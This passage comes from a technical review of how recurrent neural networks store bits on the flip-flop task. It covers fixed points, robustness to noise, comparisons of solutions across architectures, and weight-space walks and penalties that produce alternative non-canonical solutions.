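To test whether the graph predicts robustness, Ceni and colleagues chose two networks with the same training error, about 0.0001. They ran both on the same 100,000-step input and added random noise to every unit's total input at every step. They tested eight noise levels, with standard deviations from 0.0001 to 0.16.

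| | Less robust network | More robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded connections found | 2 | 0 |
| Effective excitability of the connections leaving each attractor | unequal | roughly equal |
| Noise level at which performance broke down | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The more robust network tolerated almost twice as much noise, although its training error was no better. Ceni and colleagues offer two explanations. A low threshold lets noise set off a transition, and an attractor with unequal connections may have one neighbouring basin that is much closer or larger than the others. The two networks differ in both respects, so comparing them cannot separate the explanations, and one pair of networks is too few to establish a general rule.

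Their thresholds are also not ideal for predicting the effects of noise. Pulses push the state within the switching subspace, but noise acts on all 500 units independently. At a standard deviation of 0.08, the noise vector has a length of about 1.8 at each step, but its component along any given direction is typically only about 0.08. Noise could push the state across a nearby boundary outside the subspace, which the grid would not detect. The unrestricted threshold $\delta_{\text{th}}$ covers every direction, but computing it on a grid in 500 dimensions is impossible.

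Dabholkar and Barak later found a way to estimate that distance. They train a second neural network to compute a function $\psi$ of the hidden state that grows exponentially as the system runs without input:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\psi(\mathbf{x}(t)) = \lambda\,\psi(\mathbf{x}(t)), \qquad \lambda > 0.$$

This $\lambda$ is a growth rate, unrelated to the constant in ridge regression. A state on a basin boundary stays there and never reaches an attractor. If $\psi$ were nonzero on the boundary, it would grow without limit over time, so a smooth $\psi$ must be zero there. For the system $dx/dt = x - x^3$, which has attractors at $\pm 1$, the function $\psi = x/\sqrt{|1 - x^2|}$ satisfies the equation with $\lambda = 1$ and is zero only at the boundary, $x = 0$.

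Once $\psi$ is known, an optimiser can search in all directions for the nearest state where $\psi$ is zero. Dabholkar and Barak ran this search on a 64-unit network trained on the one-bit task, and found a shorter push to the boundary than the straight line towards the other attractor or any of the random curves they tried. The method does not guarantee that the learned boundary is accurate, and they did not use it to predict how much noise a network can tolerate.

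### Directions that hold little variance

Ceni and colleagues found that the fixed points of the accurate two-bit network lie almost exactly in a plane. Pulses carry the state out of this plane when it switches between attractors. The switching subspace of each attractor has three dimensions and usually does not line up with the plane. The dynamics still look two-dimensional in a principal component analysis, because the trajectory stays close to the plane most of the time.

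These directions hold little variance because the network uses them only briefly. Suppose each bit corresponds to a position of $+1$ or $-1$ along its own direction, and each channel's pulses push the state by $+1$ or $-1$ along a separate direction for one step. If each channel has a pulse in 5% of steps, the two memory directions have a variance of 1 each and the two pulse directions 0.05 each. The memory directions contain $2/2.1$, or about 95%, of the total. An analyst who kept enough components to explain 95% of the variance would discard both pulse directions, even though every flip uses one of them.

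As with the 2013 network, a plot of the first few components reasonably shows where the memories are, but it can misrepresent how the network moves between them. For example, a map of the basins drawn in the attractor plane is correct only for states in that plane. A pulse moves the state out of the plane, and its projection may then fall on one side of the plotted boundary while the network settles on the other. A separate principal component analysis of the jumps from each attractor avoids this problem. Any method that reduces a network to its leading components before analysing how it switches can mislead in the same way.

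The measurements show that the state leaves the plane during a flip, but they do not show that the flip requires it. Part of the excursion might decay without affecting the outcome. Moving the state back to the plane after a pulse and seeing where it settles could test this, but Ceni and colleagues do not report such a test.

If each memory in a two-bit network has one attractor, the mirror symmetry alone would place all four attractors in a plane, because they form two opposite pairs, $\pm\mathbf{a}$ and $\pm\mathbf{b}$. Their flat arrangement is therefore not evidence that training found a simple solution. A three-bit network's eight attractors would form four opposite pairs, which can span four dimensions, so the same symmetry does not explain why they should form a cube in three. The three-bit graph would also have 24 needed connections and 32 unneeded ones, compared with eight and four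 for two bits.

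## Surveys of trained networks across architectures

Sussillo and Barak studied networks that fed their outputs back to their units and had no constant terms, as did Ceni and colleagues. Both features impose some order on the memory states before learning starts. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks without output feedback on the three-bit task, adjusting all weights and constant terms. More than 90% of these networks had the same number of fixed points, and the links between those points varied much less with architecture than the shape of the activity did. This is the broadest evidence for the canonical solution, but it does not show that every trained network uses it.

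### The networks and their gates

The survey covered all 96 combinations of four architectures, two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. For each combination, Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for good training settings and then trained 30 networks from different random seeds. Every trial had 100 steps, with a 5% chance of a pulse on each channel at each step.

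The simplest of the four architectures is the vanilla network, which has no gates. The other three add them as follows:

- The update-gate network (UGRNN) has one gate per unit, which sets the fraction of the unit's old activity that it keeps at each step.
- The gated recurrent unit (GRU) adds a reset gate, which scales the old activities before they contribute to the new ones.
- The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps a separate set of cell values, and its gates control how much of each cell value to keep, how much to add and how much to pass on to the other units.

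Gates make long memories easier to learn. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of neural computation, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) explain that during training, the error signal in a vanilla network tends to vanish or explode as it travels back through time. In an LSTM, it passes almost unchanged through a cell whose forget gate is close to 1.

Gates affect fixed points less than one might expect. The UGRNN's update is

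$$\mathbf{h}_t = \mathbf{c} + \mathbf{g}\cdot(\mathbf{h}_{t-1} - \mathbf{c}), \qquad \mathbf{c} = f(\mathbf{b}^c + W^{ch}\mathbf{h}_{t-1} + W^{cx}\mathbf{x}_t),$$

where every entry of the gate $\mathbf{g}$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The state stays still only if $\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{c}$, whatever the gate's value. A UGRNN therefore has exactly the same fixed points as a vanilla network with weights $W^{ch}$ and constants $\mathbf{b}^c$. Training may choose different weights for the two architectures, but they can rest in the same kinds of arrangement. The GRU's reset gate and the LSTM's gates do enter the fixed-point equations, so agreement with those architectures is more informative.

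An update gate can still change the stability of a fixed point. Consider two ReLU units that inhibit each other:

$$h_1 \leftarrow \max(0,\, 1 - 2h_2), \qquad h_2 \leftarrow \max(0,\, 1 - 2h_1).$$

This vanilla network stores one bit in which unit is active. It has stable fixed points at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and an unstable one at $(1/3, 1/3)$. The Jacobian's eigenvalues at the unstable point are 2 and −2, so its index is 2. Adding a gate that keeps half of the old activity leaves all three points in place but changes these eigenvalues to 1.5 and −0.5, so the unstable point becomes a saddle of index 1.

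The example also shows that the activation function affects how a network represents a memory. Unlike a tanh network, a vanilla ReLU network cannot store a bit as the sign of one unit's activity, because ReLU activities cannot be negative.

### Comparing the shape of the activity

To compare representational geometry, Maheswaranathan and colleagues used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). It tests how well a linear transformation can match the activity of two networks that receive the same inputs:

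1. Run both networks on the same test inputs and record their hidden states.
2. Apply principal component analysis to each network's states and keep enough components to explain about 95% of the variance.
3. Find a weighted sum of one network's components and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible. Then find the next such pair, uncorrelated with the previous ones, and continue until one network has no components left.
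4. Average the correlation coefficients and subtract the result from 1 to get a distance.

The method treats a cube, a rotated cube and a skewed box as identical because it allows any invertible linear transformation of the components it keeps. It can still treat two networks as different if one has large variations in activity that the other lacks, even if these variations don't affect the outputs.

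For example, suppose network A stores each bit as $\pm 1$ along its own direction. Network B stores the first two bits the same way but stores the third as only $\pm 0.3$. B also stores the product of the first two bits, as $\pm 1$, along a fourth direction. If all eight memory states are equally common, B's three largest components account for 97% of its variance. The 95% cutoff therefore removes the third bit, although a readout can recover it perfectly. The correlations with A are 1, 1 and 0, so the distance is 1/3. With a 98% cutoff, B would keep the third bit and the distance would fall to 0.

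In the survey, SVCCA distances grouped the networks by architecture and by activation function, even though the trajectories of all the architectures roughly traced the corners of a cube when plotted in three dimensions.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues repeated the comparison with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which weights directions by their variance instead of discarding those with little variance. Like SVCCA, CKA is unaffected by rotation and uniform scaling, but other linear transformations can change it. If one network's memory states form a cube and another's form the same cube stretched threefold along one axis, their SVCCA distance is 0, but their CKA similarity is about 0.70 rather than 1. CKA again grouped the networks by architecture, so the 95% cutoff alone does not explain the result.

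Neither measure reliably shows whether two networks compute the same thing. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also compared trained and untrained vanilla networks on another task, which required adding up one of two noisy inputs and ignoring the other. By the SVCCA measure, a trained tanh network could be more similar to an untrained tanh network than to a trained ReLU network. In such cases, the activation function affected the similarity score more than the network's ability to do the task did.

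### Comparing fixed points as graphs

The other comparison ignores the shape of the activity and examines where trajectories lead. It describes each network's fixed-point topology as a graph:

1. Find the network's fixed points with the inputs set to zero.
2. Start the network a small distance from each fixed point, and record the fixed point at which it settles. Repeat this 100 times for each point.
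3. Draw an arrow from each starting point to each point where runs ended, weighted by the proportion of runs that ended there.
4. Put the fixed points in order by their outputs, comparing output 1 first and using outputs 2 and 3 to break ties.
5. Write the weights as a matrix in this order. The distance between two networks is the Euclidean distance between their matrices, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

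The table shows the expected weights for the design made of three independent units, which has 27 fixed points.

| Starting point | Number of points | Where the runs end |
|---|---|---|
| Memory state | 8 | Always at the same memory state |
| Saddle of index 1 | 12 | Half at each of two memory states |
| Saddle of index 2 | 6 | A quarter at each of four memory states |
| Centre, index 3 | 1 | An eighth at each of eight memory states |

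Maheswaranathan and colleagues show one trained network as representative. It has eight stable fixed points, one for each memory state, and saddles of index 1, 2 and 3. The saddles in the 27-point design have the same indices, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues do not state how many of each their network has. In the surveyed networks, every unstable point led to at least two nearby stable points.

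When the researchers compared the graphs, the differences between architectures and activation functions largely disappeared. They concluded that all the architectures had converged on very similar solutions.

### Limits on the claim of universality

The graph comparison requires every network to have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks that didn't have the most common number. They call this the analysis's one major limitation. A network's count could differ because its solution was different or because the search had missed a fixed point, and discarding the network hides both possibilities.

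The discarded networks made up less than 10% of the total, or at most 287 of 2,880. The survey does not report how they were distributed across combinations of architecture and activation function. Discarding them would matter little if they were spread evenly, but each combination has only 360 networks, so the discarded group could include most of the networks from one combination.

It also does not report the most common number of fixed points, so it cannot establish that 27 is typical. Even if two networks both had 27, the points could be arranged differently. For example, nine stable points, 13 saddles of index 1 and five of index 2 also make 27, and they satisfy the index-sum rule because $9 - 13 + 5 = 1$. The graph would reveal the ninth stable point only if the comparison is precise enough.

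That precision is uncertain. With 100 runs per point, chance alone would put two graphs of the same 27-point network at a root-mean-square distance of about 0.48. A real difference in which memory state one index-1 saddle leads to would produce a distance of only 0.71, before sampling error. Ordering mistakes can produce larger distances. Swapping two index-1 saddles that share no memory state puts otherwise identical graphs 1.41 apart.

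Such mistakes are easy to make. In the 27-point design, nine points have a first output of exactly −1, but in a trained network their first outputs would differ slightly. Without rounding, these differences would determine the order. Rounding may still not be enough for the saddles, because most saddles in the ideal grid had no close match in Tamura and Tanaka's networks.

Random errors of this kind would make all the graphs look different, whatever their architecture, and could therefore hide real differences between architectures. The absence of clusters is weaker evidence of similarity than small distances would be, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues give no numerical comparison of distances within and between architectures.

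They instead judged similarity from two-dimensional plots made by multidimensional scaling, which draws each network as a dot and matches the distances between dots to the measured distances as closely as possible. The match cannot always be exact. For example, if four networks are all equally different from one another, no arrangement on a plane puts their dots all the same distance apart. The plots also covered only part of the survey. One compared architectures using tanh, and the other compared activation functions using vanilla networks. The 36 configurations that combine ReLU with gates appear in neither.

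The count of fixed points includes slow points, which affects gated networks more than vanilla ones. If a UGRNN's gate is 0.999, each step changes a unit's activity by a thousandth of the difference between $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{c}$. This makes $q$ a million times smaller than it would be without the gate. A cutoff that excludes slow points from a vanilla network could therefore include many in a gated one, and some of the survey's "stable fixed points" may not hold a memory forever.

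Results on the other two tasks in the survey were mixed. In networks trained to produce sine waves, the fixed-point topology did not vary systematically with architecture or activation function. In networks trained to add up one of two noisy inputs, it clustered by activation function but not strongly by architecture. The abstract therefore says that the topology "often appears universal", and the discussion mentions only "hints of universality".

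Citing the 2019 survey, Al Mubasher and Awad write that the topology is "conserved" across populations of trained networks, and that networks trained on the same task "converge to dynamically equivalent solutions". This goes beyond the survey's evidence. In mathematics, two systems are usually equivalent if a continuous, reversible map between their state spaces carries the trajectories of one onto those of the other. No such map exists between the full state spaces of a 64-unit and a 256-unit vanilla network, because the spaces have different dimensions. The networks could be equivalent on a smaller set of states that includes the attractors and the paths between them, but the survey did not test this.

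All the networks in the survey learned by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, with at least a small penalty on large weights. The results therefore show which solutions this kind of training tends to find, and other solutions may exist that it rarely reaches.

### Gated neural ODEs

Kim, Can and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Trainability, Expressivity and Interpretability in Gated Neural ODEs*, tested whether the eight stable points also appear in networks with more complicated dynamics. A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a continuous-time network in which a feedforward network with several layers calculates the velocity of the hidden state. Their gated version follows the equation

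$$\tau\frac{d\mathbf{h}}{dt} = G(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{x}) \cdot \big[-\mathbf{h} + F(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{x})\big],$$

where $F$ and $G$ are feedforward networks, $\tau$ is a time constant, and the values of $G$ lie between 0 and 1. If $F$ and $G$ have only one layer each, this is a continuous-time UGRNN, which Kim and colleagues call a minimal GRU. If $G$ is also fixed at 1, it is a vanilla network. As in the UGRNN, the gate affects how fast the state moves but not where it can rest.

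On the standard task with pulses of ±1, Kim and colleagues trained five types of network: vanilla, minimal GRU, GRU, neural ODE and gated neural ODE. Each type had 6, 12 or 18 state variables, giving 15 combinations. They searched for fixed points in the networks whose mean squared error on new trials was below 0.01. A network with otherwise perfect outputs could meet this threshold with the wrong sign in at most one output value in 400.

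Thirteen of the 15 combinations passed, and every network that passed had eight stable fixed points, one for each memory state. The two that failed were the six-variable vanilla network, with an error of 0.033, and the six-variable neural ODE, with an error of 0.016. Kim and colleagues do not describe these networks' fixed points, so the results do not show whether a less accurate network has a different solution or an imperfect version of the same one.

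This sample is much smaller than the 2019 survey's, but the result is more specific because it concerns the number of stable points in each network rather than distances between graphs. It also extends the finding to networks whose velocity comes from three hidden layers of 100 units each. Such a network can produce very complicated flows with only six state variables, yet training still led to eight stable points.

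In this version of the task, pulses never started on two channels at the same time, although each lasted two time steps and could overlap with another. Training therefore gave the networks little exposure to simultaneous flips, during which the state might pass near a saddle of index 2. The result is good evidence for the eight memory states but weaker evidence about the rest of the 27-point grid.

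### Pulses of varying size

Kim and colleagues then gave each pulse a random size between −1 and 1, and each output had to hold that value until the next pulse on its channel. The network now had to store three continuous values instead of three signs.

Eight stable points are not enough for this. A network that remembered only each pulse's sign would do best by outputting 0.5 or −0.5, which gives a mean squared error of $1/12$, or about 0.083. If a network stored $k$ evenly spaced levels per channel, the error would be $1/(3k^2)$, so it would need six levels to get below 0.01, and therefore $6 \times 6 \times 6 = 216$ stable points. It could instead use a continuous attractor, a connected set of fixed points that attracts nearby states but lets the state rest anywhere on it.

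The table shows the lowest errors for six-variable networks on both versions of the task and for 100-variable networks on the new version. For the new version, Kim and colleagues tried 27 combinations of training settings for each network type and size.

| Network | Pulses of ±1, 6 variables | Varying pulses, 6 variables | Varying pulses, 100 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.033 | 0.025 or more | below 0.016 |
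| Minimal GRU | below 0.01 | 0.025 or more | below 0.016 |
| GRU | below 0.01 | 0.025 or more | below 0.01 |
| Neural ODE | 0.016 | 0.025 or more | did not train successfully |
| Gated neural ODE | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

The type of solution changed as well. At many of the points the search found in the 100-variable gated networks, the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue had a real part close to zero. These points are marginally stable, so a small displacement in some direction neither grows nor shrinks noticeably. A continuous attractor would produce such points. The search accepted any point with a speed below 0.01, so it could include slow points as well as true fixed points.

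The vanilla network was different. Kim and colleagues suggest that it combined stable and marginally stable points, but the median of the largest real parts was about 2.6, so more than half of the points they found were unstable. They report that the unstable points were scattered around the stable ones and may have helped direct the state towards them.

The solutions are easier to see in a gated neural ODE with two state variables, which Kim and colleagues trained on several versions of the two-bit task. With pulses of ±1, the network had four stable fixed points, and each pulse that changed the memory moved the state from one to another. When pulse sizes ranged between −1 and 1, it instead had a filled square of points where the state barely moved. Doubling the range on one channel turned the square into a rectangle.

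In another version, both channels pulsed together, and the two pulse sizes always defined a point between 1 and 2 units from the origin. The values to be stored formed a ring, but the network learned a filled disc, so it could store many values absent from training. On pulses between 0.5 and 1 unit from the origin, its error was only 0.005. It did worse on smaller pulses, which it tended to treat as no input, and failed on pulses larger than those in training, with an error of 0.49.

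These results indicate that the eight-point solution depends on fixed pulse sizes. The same kind of network learns separate points when its outputs take separate values, and a continuous surface when they take a continuous range.

The varying-pulse task also does little to constrain the shape of the activity. Three dimensions are enough to store three continuous values, and a gated neural ODE with only three state variables reached an error below 0.01. But in the successful 100-variable networks, more than ten principal components were needed to explain 90% of the variance. A penalty on large weights reduced accuracy, and even the best networks trained with it required more than seven. In one other gated neural ODE trained with this penalty, three components explained almost all the variance.

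### Other kinds of network

Smaller studies support the eight-point solution under other conditions. *Exploring Flip Flop memories and beyond* reproduces the cube-like arrangement in four networks with ordinary gradient training, though the cube's orientation varies. This variation need not mean that the solutions differ. If the three bits account for equal variance, principal component analysis does not determine a unique set of axes within the cube's space.

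Huang and colleagues trained their 64-unit tanh networks on much more frequent input, with a probability of 0.3 per step for each channel. If 0.3 is the chance of a pulse, a channel stays silent for 20 steps in a row less than 0.1% of the time, and two or more channels pulse together in about 22% of steps. The networks developed eight stable fixed points even though training had almost never required them to hold a bit for more than 20 steps. Permanent storage can therefore emerge without long silences in the training data.

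Trained networks reach the canonical solution less reliably when they have few nonlinear units. When Tamura and Tanaka trained small networks directly, 29% of three-bit networks with six ReLUs reached it, and about 48% of two-bit networks with four ReLUs had the corresponding four stable points. Using more ReLUs generally improved these rates. Training a network with ten ReLUs, replacing some of them with linear units and then retraining it also helped, raising the success rates for networks with few ReLUs to about 78% for three bits and 92% for two.

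These percentages are not directly comparable with the 2019 survey's figure of more than 90%. Tamura and Tanaka calculated fixed points exactly and required the stable ones to be in the right places, but they did not require the networks to perform the task accurately. The 2019 survey included only accurate networks and required only that their total number of fixed points match.

Neuroscientists also use the task with leaky firing-rate networks, which keep part of each unit's old activity at every step and resemble biological circuits more closely than LSTMs do. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* analyses low-rank versions of these networks on flip-flop tasks with various numbers of bits. *Understanding and controlling the geometry of memory organization in RNNs* (2025) uses the three-bit task to check whether its findings about memory geometry extend to strongly connected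 firing-rate networks.

The same study also tests a simpler learning rule than backpropagation through time. The rule needs no overall error signal, which makes it more plausible as a model of learning in the brain. It created a stable fixed point for each of several cues after as few as 12 presentations of the cue sequence. Each cue brings the network close to the corresponding fixed point, where it then settles. In the flip-flop task, by contrast, the fixed point that a pulse leads to also depends on the other two stored bits.

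All these networks have continuous activities rather than spikes. In a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a standard simplified model that Al Mubasher and Awad describe, the voltage rises until it reaches a threshold, then the neuron spikes and its voltage resets. The voltage of a neuron that keeps firing is never constant, so a spiking network that stores a bit through sustained firing cannot strictly be at a fixed point. To test for the canonical solution, a researcher would have to look for steady time-averaged firing rates or repeating patterns of spikes.

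### Surveys of the differences between solutions

*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) questions the assumption that training on a task leads to a universal solution. In a two-neuron network trained on a task with several possible solutions, it traces the final solution back to the initial weights. For larger networks, it reduces each network's dynamics to a compact graph and uses the graphs to sort the solutions to each task into a few types. This avoids the main weakness of the 2019 comparison, which excluded any network with an unusual number of fixed points.

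*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) is a larger survey that compares the behaviour, dynamics and weights of 3,400 networks across four tasks, including the flip-flop. It stresses that networks with similar performance can have "strikingly different internal solutions". This need not contradict the 2019 results, because two flip-flop networks could have very different weights and activity while both storing their memories at eight stable fixed points.

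Both surveys sample the solutions that training produces. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) instead penalises new networks for resembling earlier ones. On the three-bit task, the resulting networks have measurably different dynamics from standard ones.

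## Networks that solve the task in other ways

Surveys cover only the solutions that ordinary training reaches, so several groups have looked for others. Some altered a trained network while keeping its outputs almost unchanged, and others added a term to the training objective. Both approaches produced networks that hold three bits without the canonical arrangement of fixed points. Some of these networks fail on inputs that ordinary training rarely or never includes.

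### Weight changes that leave the outputs alone

A network can lose its stable fixed points without any change in its outputs, as this two-unit example shows:

$$a_t = \tanh(2a_{t-1} + 6u_t), \qquad b_t = \tanh(-k\,b_{t-1} + u_t).$$

The sign of $a$ stores one bit, and the readout uses only $a$. The unit $b$ receives the same pulses but affects nothing else. With $k = 0.5$, the network has stable fixed points at about $(\pm 0.957, 0)$ and a saddle at the origin.

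Now suppose $k$ rises gradually to 2. The outputs don't change, because $a$ never depends on $b$. But $b$ contributes an eigenvalue of $-k$ at every fixed point, so all three points gain an unstable direction when $k$ passes 1. After a pulse, $b$ then settles into alternating between a positive and a negative value, so each memory becomes a two-step cycle. At $k = 2$, a search for fixed points would find three, all unstable, although the network stores its bit as well as before.

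Changing $k$ is a flat direction in weight space, meaning a change to the weights that barely affects the outputs. A trained network has many flat directions, but they usually involve all its weights at once. Huang and colleagues find and follow them with a method called Hessian Null Space Continuation (HNC). It starts from a trained network with weights $\theta_0$, called the anchor, and measures how far the outputs $f_\theta$ of an altered network depart from the anchor's:

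$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f_\theta(\mathbf{x}) - f_{\theta_0}(\mathbf{x})\|^2.$$

The average runs over a fixed set of input sequences. This function-matching loss is never negative and is zero at the anchor, so its gradient there is also zero. For a small weight change $\delta$, the loss is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. The outputs change quickly when the weights move along eigenvectors of $H$ with large eigenvalues, and hardly at all when they move along eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero.

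An HNC walk repeats these steps:

1. Find the flat directions, which are the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues fall below a chosen fraction of the largest one.
2. Take a small step along a flat direction.
3. Restore the outputs with a few steps of gradient descent on the function-matching loss.
4. Keep the result if the task loss is below a ceiling. Otherwise undo the step and try a smaller one.
5. Recompute the flat directions regularly, because they change as the weights move.

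The restoring steps limit the change in outputs but do not remove it. In one test with large moves, twelve restoring steps after each move reduced the final task loss from 6.6 to 3.6 times the anchor's. Making small moves was more effective than correcting large ones afterward.

HNC can also steer a walk to increase some quantity $\varphi$, such as the difference between two networks' activity. It follows the gradient of $\varphi$ after shrinking its component along each eigenvector by a factor of $1/(1 + \lambda/\mu)$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue and $\mu$ is a constant. A component with $\lambda = \mu$ shrinks to half its size, and one with $\lambda = 100\mu$ shrinks to about 1%. When Huang and colleagues left out this shrinking step, the network stopped performing the task within a few dozen steps of the walk.

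They hold the anchor's outputs fixed instead of the task loss because training stops before the gradient of the task loss reaches zero, so a step along a flat direction can still raise the loss. They tested this on four anchors by walking 300 steps along the flat direction in which the task loss rose fastest. The task loss grew roughly tenfold on walks designed to preserve it, but stayed within 10% of its starting value on walks that preserved the outputs.

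### What the walks found

The main experiment used five tanh networks of 64 units, each with 4,611 parameters. Huang and colleagues trained them until the mean squared error fell below 0.00005, and all five had the canonical eight stable fixed points. The number of flat directions depends on the cutoff, because the eigenvalues decrease smoothly. About 96% of directions count as flat with a cutoff of a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue, and about 37% with a cutoff of a ten-millionth.

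Three kinds of walk started from each anchor, with three repeats of each. An undirected walk followed one random heading through the flat directions. The second kind was steered away from the anchor in representational geometry, measured by CKA. The third was steered away in dynamics, measured by dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which compares linear models fitted to the networks' trajectories. All walks kept the task loss below 0.01, which is low for the task but 200 times the level at which training had stopped, so some of the altered networks were less precise than their anchors.

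During undirected exploration, the eight fixed points disappeared. In their place, Huang and colleagues found a continuous manifold with eight distinct regions, one for each memory state. Between pulses, the hidden state kept moving inside its region, mostly in directions that don't affect the readout. In the directions that the readout uses, the states formed eight compact clusters, so the outputs stayed nearly constant.

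The state of the drifting network does not come to rest, whereas in networks that store pulses of varying size, which have continuous attractors, it can rest anywhere on a surface. The drifting network must still have a fixed point, though that point need not be stable. Its update is a continuous map from the cube of activities between −1 and 1 into itself, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem every such map leaves at least one point unchanged.

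The steered walks changed the number of fixed points and produced visibly different trajectories. They also moved further from the anchor than the undirected walks, by both measures of distance, while changing the weights less.

These networks matched the anchor on ordinary trials but not under all conditions. The table lists the endpoints that had trouble in each test.

| Test | Endpoints with reported weaknesses |
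|---|---|
| Long periods without input | DSA-steered, whose memory drifted |
| Disturbances to the hidden state | CKA-steered |
| Pulses weaker than in training | DSA-steered and undirected |
| Pulses stronger than in training | Undirected |
| Pulses rarer than in training | DSA-steered, the first to lose accuracy |

Each endpoint therefore had at least one weakness that ordinary trials did not reveal. The frequent pulses in training help explain the problems with long silences, because neither training on such inputs nor matching the anchor's outputs on them does much to preserve a memory when pulses are far apart.

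Independent training produced far less variety than the steered walks. Of 470 networks compared, 50 were trained independently, including the ten anchors from which the walks began. On a two-dimensional map of representational distance, those 50 lay almost at a single point, while the steered walks spread far beyond it. When compared by their weights, the networks formed separate clusters, each containing one anchor and the walks that began from it. Two independently trained networks can therefore have similar activity despite very different weights, and steering can greatly change a network's activity while keeping its weights close to its anchor's.

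However, the fixed points disappeared during the undirected walks, even though by both CKA and DSA these walks moved about as far from the anchor as independently trained networks are from one another. A small distance by these measures is therefore not enough to show that two networks share the canonical solution, and a search for fixed points is still necessary.

To test whether further training would bring the altered networks back, Huang and colleagues resumed stochastic gradient descent from the steered endpoints for 8,000 steps. The task loss fell, but the weights moved only a short way and the networks came no closer to the anchor. Training on the task therefore does not always pull a network towards the usual solution when it starts elsewhere. The test covered only steered endpoints and tracked distances instead of fixed points, so it does not show whether a drifting network would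 regain its eight stable points.

Another steered walk, designed to make units removable, reduced a 64-unit network to 11 units and about 5% of the original parameters. The smaller network still got every bit right, whereas removing units directly from the anchor caused errors from the first cut. The original network therefore had much more capacity than the task needs, which leaves room for activity that doesn't affect the outputs.

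### Training networks away from the usual solution

HNC starts from a network that already has the canonical solution, so its results might apply only to networks near that one. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* describes a method that trains new networks from random weights instead. Qian and Pehlevan first trained a reference network in the ordinary way. They then trained a second network on the same task with a penalty for similarity to the first, and a third with a penalty for similarity to both.

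If the rows of $X$ hold the new network's activities at successive moments and the rows of $Y$ hold the reference network's, the similarity is

$$r^2(X, Y) = 1 - \min_M \frac{\|XM - Y\|^2}{\|Y\|^2}.$$

This is the share of the reference activity that a linear map $M$ can predict from the new activity. The calculation leaves out the directions each readout uses, because two networks with correct outputs must agree along those directions.

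Qian and Pehlevan penalise a new network when the reference activity can be predicted from its activity. If they penalised prediction in the other direction, a network could copy the reference solution and still have a low penalty, as long as it also had a large amount of irrelevant activity that was hard to predict from the reference. Adding irrelevant activity does not help under their penalty, because the reference would still be easy to predict from the new activity.

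On the three-bit task, both penalised networks sustained the memory states without fixed-point attractors. Across the study's three tasks, such networks tended to carry information in changing patterns of activity. Because the readout is linear and the correct outputs are constant between pulses, activity along the readout directions must still hold the three bits steady. The result therefore resembles the drifting network that HNC found, although the two methods differ.

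Huang and colleagues combined the two approaches. They alternated DSA-steered walks with training from scratch, each time pushing the new network away from all the earlier ones. The resulting chain of eight networks, including the anchor, had several kinds of solution:

- The first walk left only a few stable fixed points.
- The next two networks trained from scratch had no stable fixed points at all.
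- The last round produced a network with more stable fixed points than memory states.

All eight networks got more than 99.9% of bits right. For the networks without stable fixed points, a linear model fitted to the trajectories had eigenvalues concentrated near +1 and −1. An eigenvalue near +1 corresponds to slow decay, and one near −1 to a pattern that reverses at every step, as $b$ does in the two-unit example. Some of these networks may therefore store each memory as a short cycle. Searching for states that return to themselves after two updates, $F(F(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{0}), \mathbf{0}) = \mathbf{h}$, would test this, because every state in a two-step cycle does so.

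### Marginally stable points in place of saddles

A different solution also appeared in a study that aimed only to make networks easier to analyse. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, trained a GRU together with a second system that approximates it. At each step the second system picks a point $\mathbf{e}_t$ and updates its own state $\mathbf{a}_t$ with the GRU's linear approximation at that point:

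$$\mathbf{a}_t - \mathbf{e}_t = A(\mathbf{e}_t)\,(\mathbf{a}_{t-1} - \mathbf{e}_t) + B(\mathbf{e}_t)\,\mathbf{u}_t, \qquad \mathbf{e}_t = E(\mathbf{a}_{t-1}).$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ contain the derivatives of the GRU's update $F$ with respect to its hidden state and its input, calculated with the input set to zero. A small feedforward network, $E$, learns to choose the point to linearise around, so the analyst does not have to decide which fixed point to use.

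The training objective is the sum of both systems' task errors and two penalties. The first penalty is the sum of $\|\mathbf{e}_t - F(\mathbf{e}_t, \mathbf{0})\|^2$, which pushes the chosen points towards fixed points of the GRU. The second is the squared distance between the two systems' states, which keeps those states close. Training adjusts everything at once, so the GRU itself can become easier to approximate.

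Smith and colleagues used a GRU of 100 units. Without joint training, it had the usual stable fixed points at the corners of the cube, with saddles between them. With joint training, the chosen points formed eight tight clusters, one for each memory state, and points in the same cluster had almost the same linear approximation. All the points were marginally stable, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. At an eigenvalue of 0.975, a small displacement halves in about 27 steps.

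A separate numerical search confirmed that the GRU's slowest points lay at these eight places. With a looser cutoff, the search also found marginally stable points between the corners, where the saddles usually lie. Different random starting weights gave the same result. So did starting joint training from the weights of an ordinary trained GRU, which means the added terms converted a canonical solution into this one.

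The gated unit from the earlier theory, with $a = 1$, shows how such a network can flip without saddles. Let $p$ be 1 when a positive pulse arrives and $m$ be 1 when a negative pulse arrives, with both 0 otherwise. The unit's update is then

$$h_t = h_{t-1} + (1 - h_{t-1})\,p_t - (1 + h_{t-1})\,m_t.$$

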